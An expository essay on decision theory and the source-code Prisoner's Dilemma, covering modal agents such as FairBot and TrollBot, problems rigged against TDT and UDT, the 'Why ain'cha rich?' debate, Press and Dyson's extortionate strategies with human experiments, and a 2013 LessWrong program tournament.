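The same thing happens with any two modal agents that ever act differently. The agent that the opponent rewards gets R or T and the other gets P or S, so each scores higher than the other against some opponent. So no modal agent can be best against every modal opponent. Barasz and colleagues conclude that any useful idea of optimality has to accept that third parties may punish an agent for succeeding in a particular match. They compare their result with earlier work by Luca Anderlini and David Canning, who proved that optimal play is impossible in games between Turing machines (idealised computers) that can read one another's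 code.

Some policies are still clearly better than others on a given field, as the totals for the field with k TrollBots showed. But the result means we can't rank the programs without saying which opponents they will meet.

### JustBot and WaitFairBot

Restricting attention to modal agents has a cost of its own, which Barasz and colleagues illustrate with a program called JustBot. It is TrollBot with FairBot in DefectBot's place:

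```
JustBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C] then return C, else return D
```

FairBot and JustBot each cooperate if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent. But JustBot is checking how the opponent treats a different program, so a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit it. ListBot does this by cooperating with FairBot, which is on its list, and defecting against JustBot, which isn't. JustBot still cooperates with ListBot, because ListBot cooperates with FairBot. Against ListBot, FairBot gets 2 points and JustBot gets 0.

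No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because a modal agent has to treat JustBot and FairBot alike. If a standard included only modal opponents, the two programs would therefore rate equally, even though a non-modal program can exploit JustBot and no program can exploit FairBot. Allowing every opponent would separate them, but it would also allow, for any agent X, a program that defects against X alone.

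The remaining obstacle is that some opponents are too slow or complicated for a given agent to understand. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of modal agents called WaitFairBot, with one for each number K:

```
WaitFairBot_K(X): if PA+K is consistent and PA+K ⊢ [X(WaitFairBot_K) = C] then return C, else return D
```

PA+K is consistent, so the consistency condition never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating, but it does make that cooperation harder to prove. Proving that WaitFairBot cooperates requires proving that PA+K is consistent, and no system in the series weaker than PA+(K+1) can do that.

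FairBot searches only in PA, so it never finds a proof that a WaitFairBot cooperates, and both programs defect. A FairBot that searched in PA+5 would reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBots only up to K = 4. An agent with a limited proof system cannot distinguish a WaitFairBot with a large enough K from DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They sketch a proof but leave it out for length.

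CooperateBot avoids this problem because every system in the series proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it gets 2 points from every WaitFairBot. So only modal agents that cooperate with DefectBot can reach mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot, and TrollBot rewards that same policy.

Any actual field contains finitely many WaitFairBots, and an agent with a strong enough proof system can cooperate with all of them while still defecting against DefectBot. A stronger proof system doesn't help with TrollBot, because TrollBot never cooperates with a player that defects against DefectBot.

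Barasz and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every useful standard of optimality. They list finding one as an open problem.

### Problems designed to defeat one theory

It is also easy to design an unfair problem on which a given decision theory does badly, and doing badly on such a problem doesn't count against the theory. *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives an example called Discrimination, in which Omega, a reliable predictor, leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent follows TDT and otherwise puts $1 million in it.

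In the post's more interesting examples, no one checks which theory the player follows. In one, Omega offers the usual two boxes and says it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. If the simulated agent took only the opaque box, Omega put $1 million in it. Otherwise, Omega left it empty. The real player's reward then depends only on which boxes it takes.

A TDT player knows that it will choose as the simulated agent did, so it will get $1,000 if it takes both boxes and $1 million if it takes one. It therefore takes one. A CDT player can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so the million is there. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, and an EDT player can do the same. Drnickbone points out that the sure $1,000 could be raised to almost $1 million, and the other players would then get almost twice as much as the TDT player.

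drnickbone describes a version in which the TDT player does badly even when acting unpredictably. There are ten boxes, and the player may take one. Omega works out which box a TDT agent is least likely to take, and puts $1 million there. If several are tied, it uses the one with the lowest number. A TDT player can do no better than choose at random, which wins 10% of the time. Anybody else can work out that the million is in box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT player's chance of winning arbitrarily small.

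Commenters on the post suggested that a TDT agent with one extra comment in its code could tell that Omega hadn't simulated *it*, and so could safely take both boxes. Drnickbone saw two drawbacks. If agents treat slight variants of themselves as different agents, they will stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as CliqueBots defect against reworded copies. And Omega could always simulate the variant instead, so each version of TDT would still have a problem on which it loses.

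Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to follow a different theory. As drnickbone notes, a TDT agent that expected to face many of these problems would likewise seem to have a reason to turn itself into a CDT agent.

Some commenters argued that the problems are unfair because only a TDT player has to allow for being the agent in Omega's simulation, and it is in that position because of what it is rather than anything it chose. Another version addresses this objection by treating the theories equally. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000. The CDT player takes both and averages $501,000. If the TDT player also took both, each would get only $1,000.

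In this version the TDT player does worse than the CDT player, even though it makes the best choice available to it. If it copied the CDT player's choice, it would lose almost everything. So doing worse than another player on a fair problem is poor evidence against a theory, unless the losing player could have done better by choosing differently.

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the TrollBot paper, turned drnickbone's idea into a theorem about decision theories in provability logic, the logic also used to describe modal agents. Let T be any such theory, and suppose that an agent must go through a left door or a right door. The agent gets silver if it chooses the door that T would choose in this same problem, and gold if it chooses the other door.

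T's choice is well defined even though the problem refers to it, because T uses the problem's description only in statements that it tries to prove. The same is true when two FairBots meet. The problem is also provably fair, because any two agents that choose the same door get the same metal. T necessarily gets silver, while either the program that always goes left or the one that always goes right gets gold, whichever differs from T. So no theory of this type, including UDT, can do best on every fair problem.

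### When UDT does as well as possible

Fallenstein also proved a weaker result in favour of the version of UDT that chooses by searching for proofs. As *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* summarises it, for every provably fair problem there is some true statement that, when added to UDT's axioms, lets UDT get the best outcome any agent could get.

In a fair problem, each act leads to one fixed outcome, whoever performs it. If we add to PA a true axiom specifying the outcome of each act, UDT can prove that the best act leads to the best outcome. It can't prove that any act leads to something better, because the axiom is true and PA is sound. So when UDT searches from the best outcome down, it stops at an act that brings the best outcome available.

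Suppose T in the two-door problem is UDT with PA. UDT can prove that its choice will match what the problem computes, so it can prove that going left leads to silver. It finds no proof that either door leads to gold, so it goes left. Now suppose a second version of UDT has the extra axiom that left leads to silver and right leads to gold. It goes right and gets gold, because the problem still compares its choice with that of the original version. But Fallenstein's theorem also applies to the second version, so somebody can write a new problem that compares agents with that version instead. For each fair problem, there is a version of UDT that does best, but no version does best on all of them.

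The post also proves the stronger result that UDT does at least as well as any rival theory on a fair problem, provided that UDT's proof system can prove what the rival chooses and gets. UDT doesn't need a special axiom for each problem. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out that adding a sufficiently strong consistency statement is enough, as in PA+1 and PA+2.

UDT's defenders could reply that it loses on the two doors because it lacks the result of a computation. To beat UDT there, a rival that reasons has to work out what UDT does, which takes longer than UDT's own reasoning. UDT could do equally well if somebody told it what the rival chose. We would hardly call one theory wiser than another because its followers had more time to think.

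The commenter who made this reply to Fallenstein soon withdrew it. In one possible problem, Omega fills the opaque box only if a UDT agent would take one box *after* learning that a CDT agent takes both. The UDT player knows what its CDT rival does and gets, but still takes one box, because it would get only $1,000 by taking both. So a lack of computation can't explain every such loss, though it does explain the loss in the problem with the doors, where the outcome depends on a UDT agent that doesn't have the extra information.

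Fallenstein's positive result also doesn't cover TrollBot. It is about problems where the outcome depends on what an agent does, while TrollBot's move depends on what PA can prove the agent does. Two simple problems show why this matters. An agent wins the first if PA proves that it goes left, and the second if PA proves that it goes right. A program that always goes left wins the first, and one that always goes right wins the second, but an agent that learns about its problem only by searching for proofs can't win both.

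PA can't prove that such an agent goes left in one problem and right in the other. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every search by the agent would succeed and the agent would go the same way in both. PA can prove this, so if it also proved that the agent goes different ways, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do. A program that recognised the two problems by their text, as ListBot recognises its opponents, would win both easily.

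### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers were arguing about rigged tests long before anybody wrote a TrollBot. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart. Their argument was that one-boxers predictably end up richer, and that the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. The same argument applies to the players that cooperate with DefectBot and finish with 3 points instead of 2.

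The usual reply, which goes back to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), is that the one-boxer ended up richer because of a better opportunity. The two-boxer chose between nothing and $1,000, while the one-boxer chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and passed up the extra $1,000.

Wells defends this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb. A reliable observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and almost always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and almost always gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but only because of the eyes, and would get another $1,000 a month by taking both boxes. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with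 a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers then get rich because they have this property, just as Blue gets rich because of blue eyes.

Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner for decision theorists. The host lets guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and offers those who have endorsed EDT rotten rat meat or stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz thinks comparing how well people do is relevant only if they all face the same choice.

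Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad theories. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who paid only people who followed this theory would make them rich without making the theory any better. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because its predictor responds to the decision and not to how the agent reached it. To get the million, an agent only has to take one box predictably. They think it is reasonable to claim that agents can't choose which decision procedure they run, but not that agents can't choose what they do.

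They add that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory that fails elsewhere sometimes does well. But it can't be the whole case against a new theory when the dispute is about whether one-boxing is irrational.

Unlike the host of Schwarz's dinner, TrollBot doesn't respond to which theory a player endorses. If a CDT player has bound itself to cooperate with DefectBot, and PA can prove that it will, TrollBot cooperates with it. TrollBot also differs from the observer in Bluecomb, because a program's reasoning can determine the move that TrollBot looks for, but reasoning can't change the colour of Green's eyes. Wells points out that even under EDT, people who know their own eye colour should take both boxes in Bluecomb. The comparison with Newcomb's problem holds only if the neural property is as independent of the player's reasoning as eye colour is.

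A causal theorist can answer that TrollBot has already made its move by the time the program plays DefectBot. A program that TrollBot has defected against can't reach 3 points by cooperating now, even if its author could have chosen a policy that would. The claim that anybody could have chosen the rewarded policy is true of authors, and an author who follows CDT would already choose it. Applying the claim to a running program assumes that the program can be credited with the effects of its policy as well as those of its act, which causal theorists deny. So that claim shows that TrollBot doesn't discriminate against a theory, but it doesn't settle who is rational.

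The causal theorist's answer depends on a particular idea of opportunity. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to make more than $1,000. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, somebody stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never needs to. Many philosophers say that this person had no real alternative, even though nobody interfered. The paper argues that anyone who agrees with them can't defend two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to make more.

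Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, called the dispute "a standoff" and didn't think his side, the two-boxers, could win it. He asked whether everyone should at least agree that a good enough predictor could reward irrational people in advance, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded with regret that one-boxers can consistently deny this. If an EDT agent is sure when choosing that people who make a certain choice have been richly rewarded and that others haven't, EDT recommends that choice, so the choice isn't irrational by EDT's standards.

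The two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* tries to reconnect rationality with riches by treating the wealth a person creates over the long run, rather than the wealth they end up with, as the sign of rationality. If we measure what a player adds to the points already available to it, cooperating with DefectBot adds one point less than defecting, whatever TrollBot has done. Defectors therefore do better by this standard, which the causal theorist can adopt, but someone who thinks that TrollBot's move depends on the player's policy will object that it leaves out most of what the policy earns.

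### A case meant to make evidential theorists poorer

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could ask one-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?", but didn't find one. Wells claims to have found it. He starts with a version of Newcomb's problem called Viewcomb, in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing but can pay a fee not to. Once an EDT player has looked, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the opaque box is empty, so it will take both. If the predictor is 90% reliable, one-boxers average $799,000 more than two-boxers, so the EDT player will pay up to that much not to look, even though looking is free.

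The same thing can happen with TrollBot. An EDT player cooperates with DefectBot only if it hasn't seen TrollBot's move. If TrollBot's predictions are right 90% of the time, players that cooperate average 0.6 of a point more than players that defect. An EDT player would therefore give up to that much to avoid learning the move.

EDT players end up richer than CDT players in Viewcomb, even after paying a modest fee. The richest players are those who look and still take only the opaque box. Wells calls this choice insane and attributes their success to the opportunities the predictor gives them. Defenders of FDT would probably disagree, since they would leave the thousand behind even after seeing that both boxes are full.

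To give everybody the same opportunities, Wells leaves the prize to a coin. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on a fair toss. The player must take the box and can either have it free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying obviously achieves nothing. A predictor then predicts whether the player will pay for the box, and sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the prediction is that the player will take it free, the light goes on.
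- If the box contains the bill and the prediction is that the player will pay, the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, another coin toss decides.

The player can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. EDT then values the two ways of getting the box as follows.

| What the player knows | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
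|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| The light is off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing about the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the player pays for the box, the predictor must have predicted that it would pay, and the light could then be on only if the box contains the cheque. The player is certain to gain $6,000, less the $3,000 it paid. If it takes the box free, the box has a one-in-three chance of containing the bill. Similar reasoning favours paying when the light is off. Wells shows that paying is also the right choice under EDT in both cases if the predictor is 99% reliable.

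An EDT player that looks at the light will therefore pay $3,000 for the box whatever it sees. It can work this out in advance, so it pays $2,000 not to look, which lets it take the box free, and it loses $1,000 on average. A CDT player looks at the light and takes the box free whatever it sees, because its choice can't affect what is inside. It gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin decides what is in the box before the predictor does anything, so Wells says that neither player had a better opportunity and that EDT players are poorer because EDT gives bad advice.

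Wells argues that the EDT player's loss can't be blamed on its inability to bind itself, because the CDT player can't bind itself either and loses no money. The EDT player would still do as well as the CDT player if it could bind itself to take the box for free after looking.

Frank Arntzenius had earlier proposed a different case in which EDT players predictably do worse. Ahmed and Price argued in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) that it was subtly incoherent, and Wells agrees that it fails. Ahmed also rejects Wells's case, arguing in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells hasn't described a problem in which Wells's main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and says that EDT players do at least as well as CDT players in each, though usually with better opportunities. He also offers a case in which CDT players have the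 same opportunities as EDT players and end up poorer.

In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another multi-stage problem on which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Weatherson doesn't think such cases prove much, because for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other on some problems. That fits what drnickbone and Fallenstein found about problems designed to defeat a single theory.

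If Wells is right, his case counts only against EDT's reason for cooperating with DefectBot. A UDT player compares policies before seeing the light. No policy changes what the coin put in the box, so the best one is to look at the light, avoiding the fee, and take the box for free whatever the light shows. The UDT player gains $1,000 on average, the same as the CDT player, and still cooperates with DefectBot when there are enough TrollBots.

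## Cooperating with an extortioner in a repeated game

So far, cooperating with DefectBot has helped only because a different program, TrollBot, responds to it. When the same two players meet many times, a player can gain by cooperating with an exploitative opponent simply because each move affects the opponent's later moves. CDT counts such effects, so it can recommend cooperating without appealing to predictors or policies.

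The examples below use the usual payoffs from research on the repeated game, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Scores are averages per round over a long game.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe a family of strategies that they call extortionate. An extortioner holds its gain over P at a fixed multiple of the other player's gain, whatever the other player does. If x is the extortioner's average score, y the other player's and χ the multiple, then

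x − P = χ(y − P).

With a multiple of 3, for example, a player that averages 1.5 points leaves the extortioner with 2.5.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. The table gives one strategy with a multiple of 3. The last column is the number of points above 1 that the extortioner got in that round, minus three times the number above 1 that the other player got.

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Extortioner's gain | Other player's gain | Difference |
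|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To keep the multiple at 3, the extortioner needs the last column to average zero. Press and Dyson use determinants to prove that it does, which is why the wider family is called "zero-determinant strategies", but a simpler argument works for these numbers. If we count the extortioner's last move as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, its chance of cooperating next is that number plus 1/26 of the difference in the last column. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the chance is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. After a round in which only the other player cooperated, it is 0 + 7/26.

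The differences therefore track the changes in how often the extortioner cooperates. That rate always lies between 0 and 1, so over a long game the changes must average zero, and so must the differences. This holds however the other player chooses, so a player can't escape the multiple by remembering more rounds or using a cleverer rule.

No opponent can outscore the extortioner. The two players' points in any round add up to at least 2, so their average scores can't both be below 1. Since the extortioner's average gain over 1 is three times the opponent's, neither gain can be negative, and the extortioner's is at least as large.

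DefectBot has this guarantee too, so it is weaker than it sounds. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran tournaments of 1,000-round matches between dozens of strategies and found that nearly all of Press and Dyson's strategies did badly. When two extortioners play each other, for example, they soon defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again, so each gets 1 point a round from then on.

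### Why full cooperation is the best reply

Suppose the other player always cooperates, and let c be the fraction of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which it cooperated and 7/26 after one in which it defected, so

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c),

which gives c = 7/11. The extortioner gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over 1 are 30/11 and 10/11, so the multiple is 3, as it should be.

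A player that always defects may exploit the extortioner for the first few rounds. But once both defect in the same round, the extortioner stops cooperating for good, and each gets 1 point a round. A player that always cooperates gets nearly twice as much, even though the extortioner exploits it in more than a third of the rounds. Press and Dyson show that no reply does better than full cooperation. The two scores rise together, so the player's best reply is also best for the extortioner.

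We can see the causal reason by working out what a single defection costs. Suppose a player that otherwise always cooperates defects once, in a round where the extortioner cooperates. The player gets 5 points instead of 3. But the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round falls from 22/26 to 13/26, and part of this drop persists. When the other player cooperates, the extortioner is more likely to cooperate if it did so in the previous round, by 22/26 − 7/26 = 15/26, so 15/26 of the drop carries over from each round to the next. The player gets 3 points whenever both cooperate, so the total loss is

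3 × (9/26) × 1/(1 − 15/26) = 27/11,

or about 2.45 points, against a gain of 2. If the extortioner defects in the round where the player does, the player gains 1 point and later loses 21/11, or about 1.91.

The loss comes entirely in later rounds, so a player that knows it is in the last round should defect. If players instead don't know which round is the last, then by the same calculation full cooperation is the best reply as long as the chance of the game ending after each round is below 5/57, or about 9%.

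Reciprocity works badly against the extortioner. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, answers the extortioner's defections with its own. Eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again. Tit for Tat ends up with 1 point a round, the same as DefectBot.

Against a full cooperator, Press and Dyson's formulas give an extortioner with multiple χ a score of (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the cooperator (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). With a multiple of 1, both get 3, and Tit for Tat is one such fair strategy. With a multiple of 10, the cooperator gets about 1.3. As the multiple grows, the cooperator's score approaches 1, which it could have had by defecting, so a very large multiple gives it almost no reason to cooperate.

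A player can end up cooperating without understanding any of this. Press and Dyson simulated players that made small changes to their strategy whenever a change raised their score. Against an extortioner with a multiple of 5, all ten players in their example moved to the point where the extortioner got its maximum of 3.94 and the players got 1.59.

### What people do against such programs

People don't give in so readily. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0, a tenth of the values above.

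Thirty students played against an extortionate program, with a multiple of 3 or 1.5, and the other thirty played against a generous one. A generous program falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by more than its opponent does, again by a fixed multiple, so it never outscores its opponent. Against all four programs, students could expect to earn most by cooperating in every round.

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but they earned less than the generous programs did.

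| Program | Multiple | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | €0.237 |

If its opponents had always cooperated, the strongly extortionate program would have averaged about €0.37. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs, and in 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one of the thirty facing generous programs.

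Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as students giving up some of their own earnings to punish the program. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time when the program had just cooperated, compared with 22.0% when it had just defected. This is close to Tit for Tat, which does well against many opponents but not against an extortioner.

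The students may not have had time to work out the best reply to a program that acts partly at random. Hilbe and colleagues answer that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a generous program rewards the ordinary habit of returning cooperation, while a student facing an extortioner has to overcome that habit before discovering that doing so earns more.

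Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the effects of game length and of knowing that the opponent is a program. They had 256 students in China play against the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs from the earlier experiment, for either 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew that they faced a fixed computer program, while the others knew only that they had a fixed opponent.

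Extortion did better than generosity in only one of the four conditions, where students played 500 rounds and knew about the program. In that condition, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points and the generous one 2.263. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.127 points, more than it would have got from constant mutual cooperation.

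With 60 rounds and the same knowledge, the two programs scored about equally. When students didn't know that they faced a program, the generous program earned more in both the short game and the long one, and cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds. So the low cooperation in Kiel and Hamburg depended on what people believed about their opponent as well as on how little time they had.

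It is less clear which belief mattered. People may care less about fairness when they play a machine, or they may conclude that a machine won't change its strategy, so holding out is pointless. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a person they knew was following a fixed strategy. Some of their students never became more cooperative, even after 500 rounds, either because they didn't see that cooperating would earn them more or because they refused to do it.

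Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed most of this uncertainty in *Facing the Grim Truth* by telling participants exactly what their opponent would do. Participants played a robot that follows Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Grim Trigger doesn't exploit anybody, but it makes the trade-off between points now and points later simple.

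The payoffs in that experiment were 120, 75, 30 and 15, and after each round the game continued with a known probability δ. A player that always cooperates expects 75/(1 − δ) points in total, and one that defects from the start expects 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). To get the most points on average, a player should therefore cooperate in every round when δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round when it is below 0.5.

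Each participant passed a quiz on the rules and then played 24 such games. The screen showed the robot's next move before the participant chose, but only 2 of 100 university students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice in every round. In a later laboratory version with longer games, 3 of 101 participants did.

Participants responded to the incentives. In the first group of students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7. But more than half of each of the three groups cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, when cooperating could no longer benefit them. Many also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end, although the chance of it ending never changed.

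These people had no unfair treatment to resent and nobody to bargain with, yet they often missed the best reply to an opponent much simpler than an extortioner. So some of the refusals in the extortion experiments were probably mistakes. But mistakes alone don't explain why, over 500 rounds, cooperation rose among students who knew they were playing a program and fell among those who didn't.

### Refusing in order to get better terms

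Refusal can also be a sensible way to bargain. The argument for full cooperation assumes that the extortioner will never change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the case where it can change to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player that refuses to cooperate loses 10/11 of a point a round and makes the extortioner lose 30/11. That larger loss may lead the extortioner to lower its multiple.

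Suppose a player defects for n rounds out of N and has a probability w of bringing the extortioner down to a multiple of 1. If this works, the player gets 3 points a round for the remaining N − n rounds, and otherwise it goes back to cooperating for 21/11. Using long-run averages throughout, holding out is worthwhile when

w(N − n)(12/11) > n(10/11).

Refusing for the first 50 rounds of a 500-round game is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 9%. In a 60-round game, it isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to work, because only ten rounds are left to benefit from the better terms.

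Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on whether the extortioner will respond. If it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing is futile. The player may find it hard to tell, since an extortioner that is waiting for the player to give in makes the same moves as one that will never change. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can move extortioners that learn towards fairness. These strategies rely on the extortioner adjusting to improve its own score, so they don't work against one that doesn't adjust.

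Experiments with human extortioners suggest that refusing to give in sometimes limits extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to get more than their partners, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

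Extortioners are harder to resist when they have other advantages. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports a game with unequal positions and player replacement. Players in the stronger position who extorted earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Players chose for themselves whether to extort, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of player who extorts. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners who could win a bonus for outscoring their partner didn't become more cooperative when the partner refused. The bonus changes the bargaining because mutual defection no longer hurts the extortioner three times as much as the partner.

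### Why TrollBot is different

An extortioner responds to moves it has seen. If a player that has defected for a hundred rounds cooperates once, the extortioner has a 7/26 chance of cooperating in the next round. It doesn't matter why the player cooperates or whether anyone could have proved that it would. ConsistencyBot, which TrollBot treats as a defector because PA can't prove that it cooperates, would do just as well against an extortioner as CooperateBot.

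TrollBot responds only to the player's code, so once that code is fixed, a player can't get TrollBot to cooperate by behaving well. Repeating the match with DefectBot wouldn't help either, because DefectBot never rewards cooperation. The extortioner does, but only a little.

An extortioner that can adapt loses points while the player refuses to cooperate, and can end the loss by offering better terms. But TrollBot's code doesn't use its own score, so refusing gives the player no bargaining power, though it might affect how many TrollBots people write.

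If an extortioner can read the player's code before it chooses a multiple, the player faces another Newcomb problem. Suppose the extortioner uses a multiple of 3 if it predicts that the player will give in, and a multiple of 1 if it predicts that the player would defect forever against anything higher. Once it has fixed the multiple at 3, giving in has the better effects, so a CDT player cooperates and averages 21/11 points. A player whose code would refuse faces a multiple of 1 and averages 3 points, without having to carry out the refusal. FDT and UDT therefore recommend being the player that would refuse. But that policy is good only if the extortioner chooses its multiple by reading the code. Against one that always uses a multiple of 3, a player that refuses averages 1 point, while a player that gives in still averages 21/11.

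## Whether such opponents arise, and whether rewarding them creates more

A player has reason to prepare for TrollBots only if somebody writes them, and Barasz and colleagues doubt that anybody will. They expect real opponents to include programs that ignore what others will do, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and programs that respond to it sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They call PrudentBot "good enough" against such opponents, and think nobody should expect "to encounter a TrollBot or JustBot arising naturally". They don't prove this, and wonder whether their reasoning can be formalized.

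People might write a TrollBot for fun, by mistake, or because it earns them something. Once it exists, it might become common by outscoring its rivals.

### What contestants wrote

In July 2013, members of LessWrong held a contest between programs that could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function written in Scheme. It played every other entry once, and had ten seconds to read the opponent's code and return C or D. If a program returned neither, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. This rule was meant to remove any reason to crash on purpose or to make an opponent crash. The program with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

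The contest had 21 entries. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected about 80% of the time, and the next two cooperated or defected with equal probability. Another participant reran the contest 100 times, which made it clear that luck had a lot to do with this result.

| Program's author | What the program did | Points in the contest | Average over 100 reruns |
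|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, about 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 each |

selbram hadn't meant to write a DefectBot. The program was supposed to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but it never did so. The scores fit payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its 34 points from 20 matches mean that seven opponents cooperated with it. A participant who went through their code found that all but two of them would always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot as well. Another entrant admitted noticing that their own program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, and then not bothering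 to change it. Cooperation with a defector was therefore fairly common in this field, though hardly anything rewarded it.

Rewards for cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, were easier to find. The contest announcement included a sample entry that cooperated if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. Participants called this kind of program JusticeBot. Before the deadline, one of them announced that they had submitted one, kept the code secret, and invited everybody else to plan accordingly. Yudkowsky joked in reply that one should surely defect against CooperateBot to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. Somebody else suggested that the secret program really did the opposite of what its author claimed, which nobody else could check without the code.

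A player can win JusticeBot's cooperation by cooperating with CooperateBot, and still defect against JusticeBot. JustBot, which bases its move on how a player treats FairBot, has the same weakness.

One participant advised sparing CooperateBot if there were likely to be more JusticeBots than CooperateBots, and predicted that the contest would go to whoever "best guesses the composition of the playing field". The exact condition is easy to work out. Let c be the number of CooperateBots and j the number of JusticeBots. Sparing a CooperateBot costs T − R, and a player that exploits JusticeBot gains T − P from each one, so sparing CooperateBots pays when

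j(T − P) > c(T − R).

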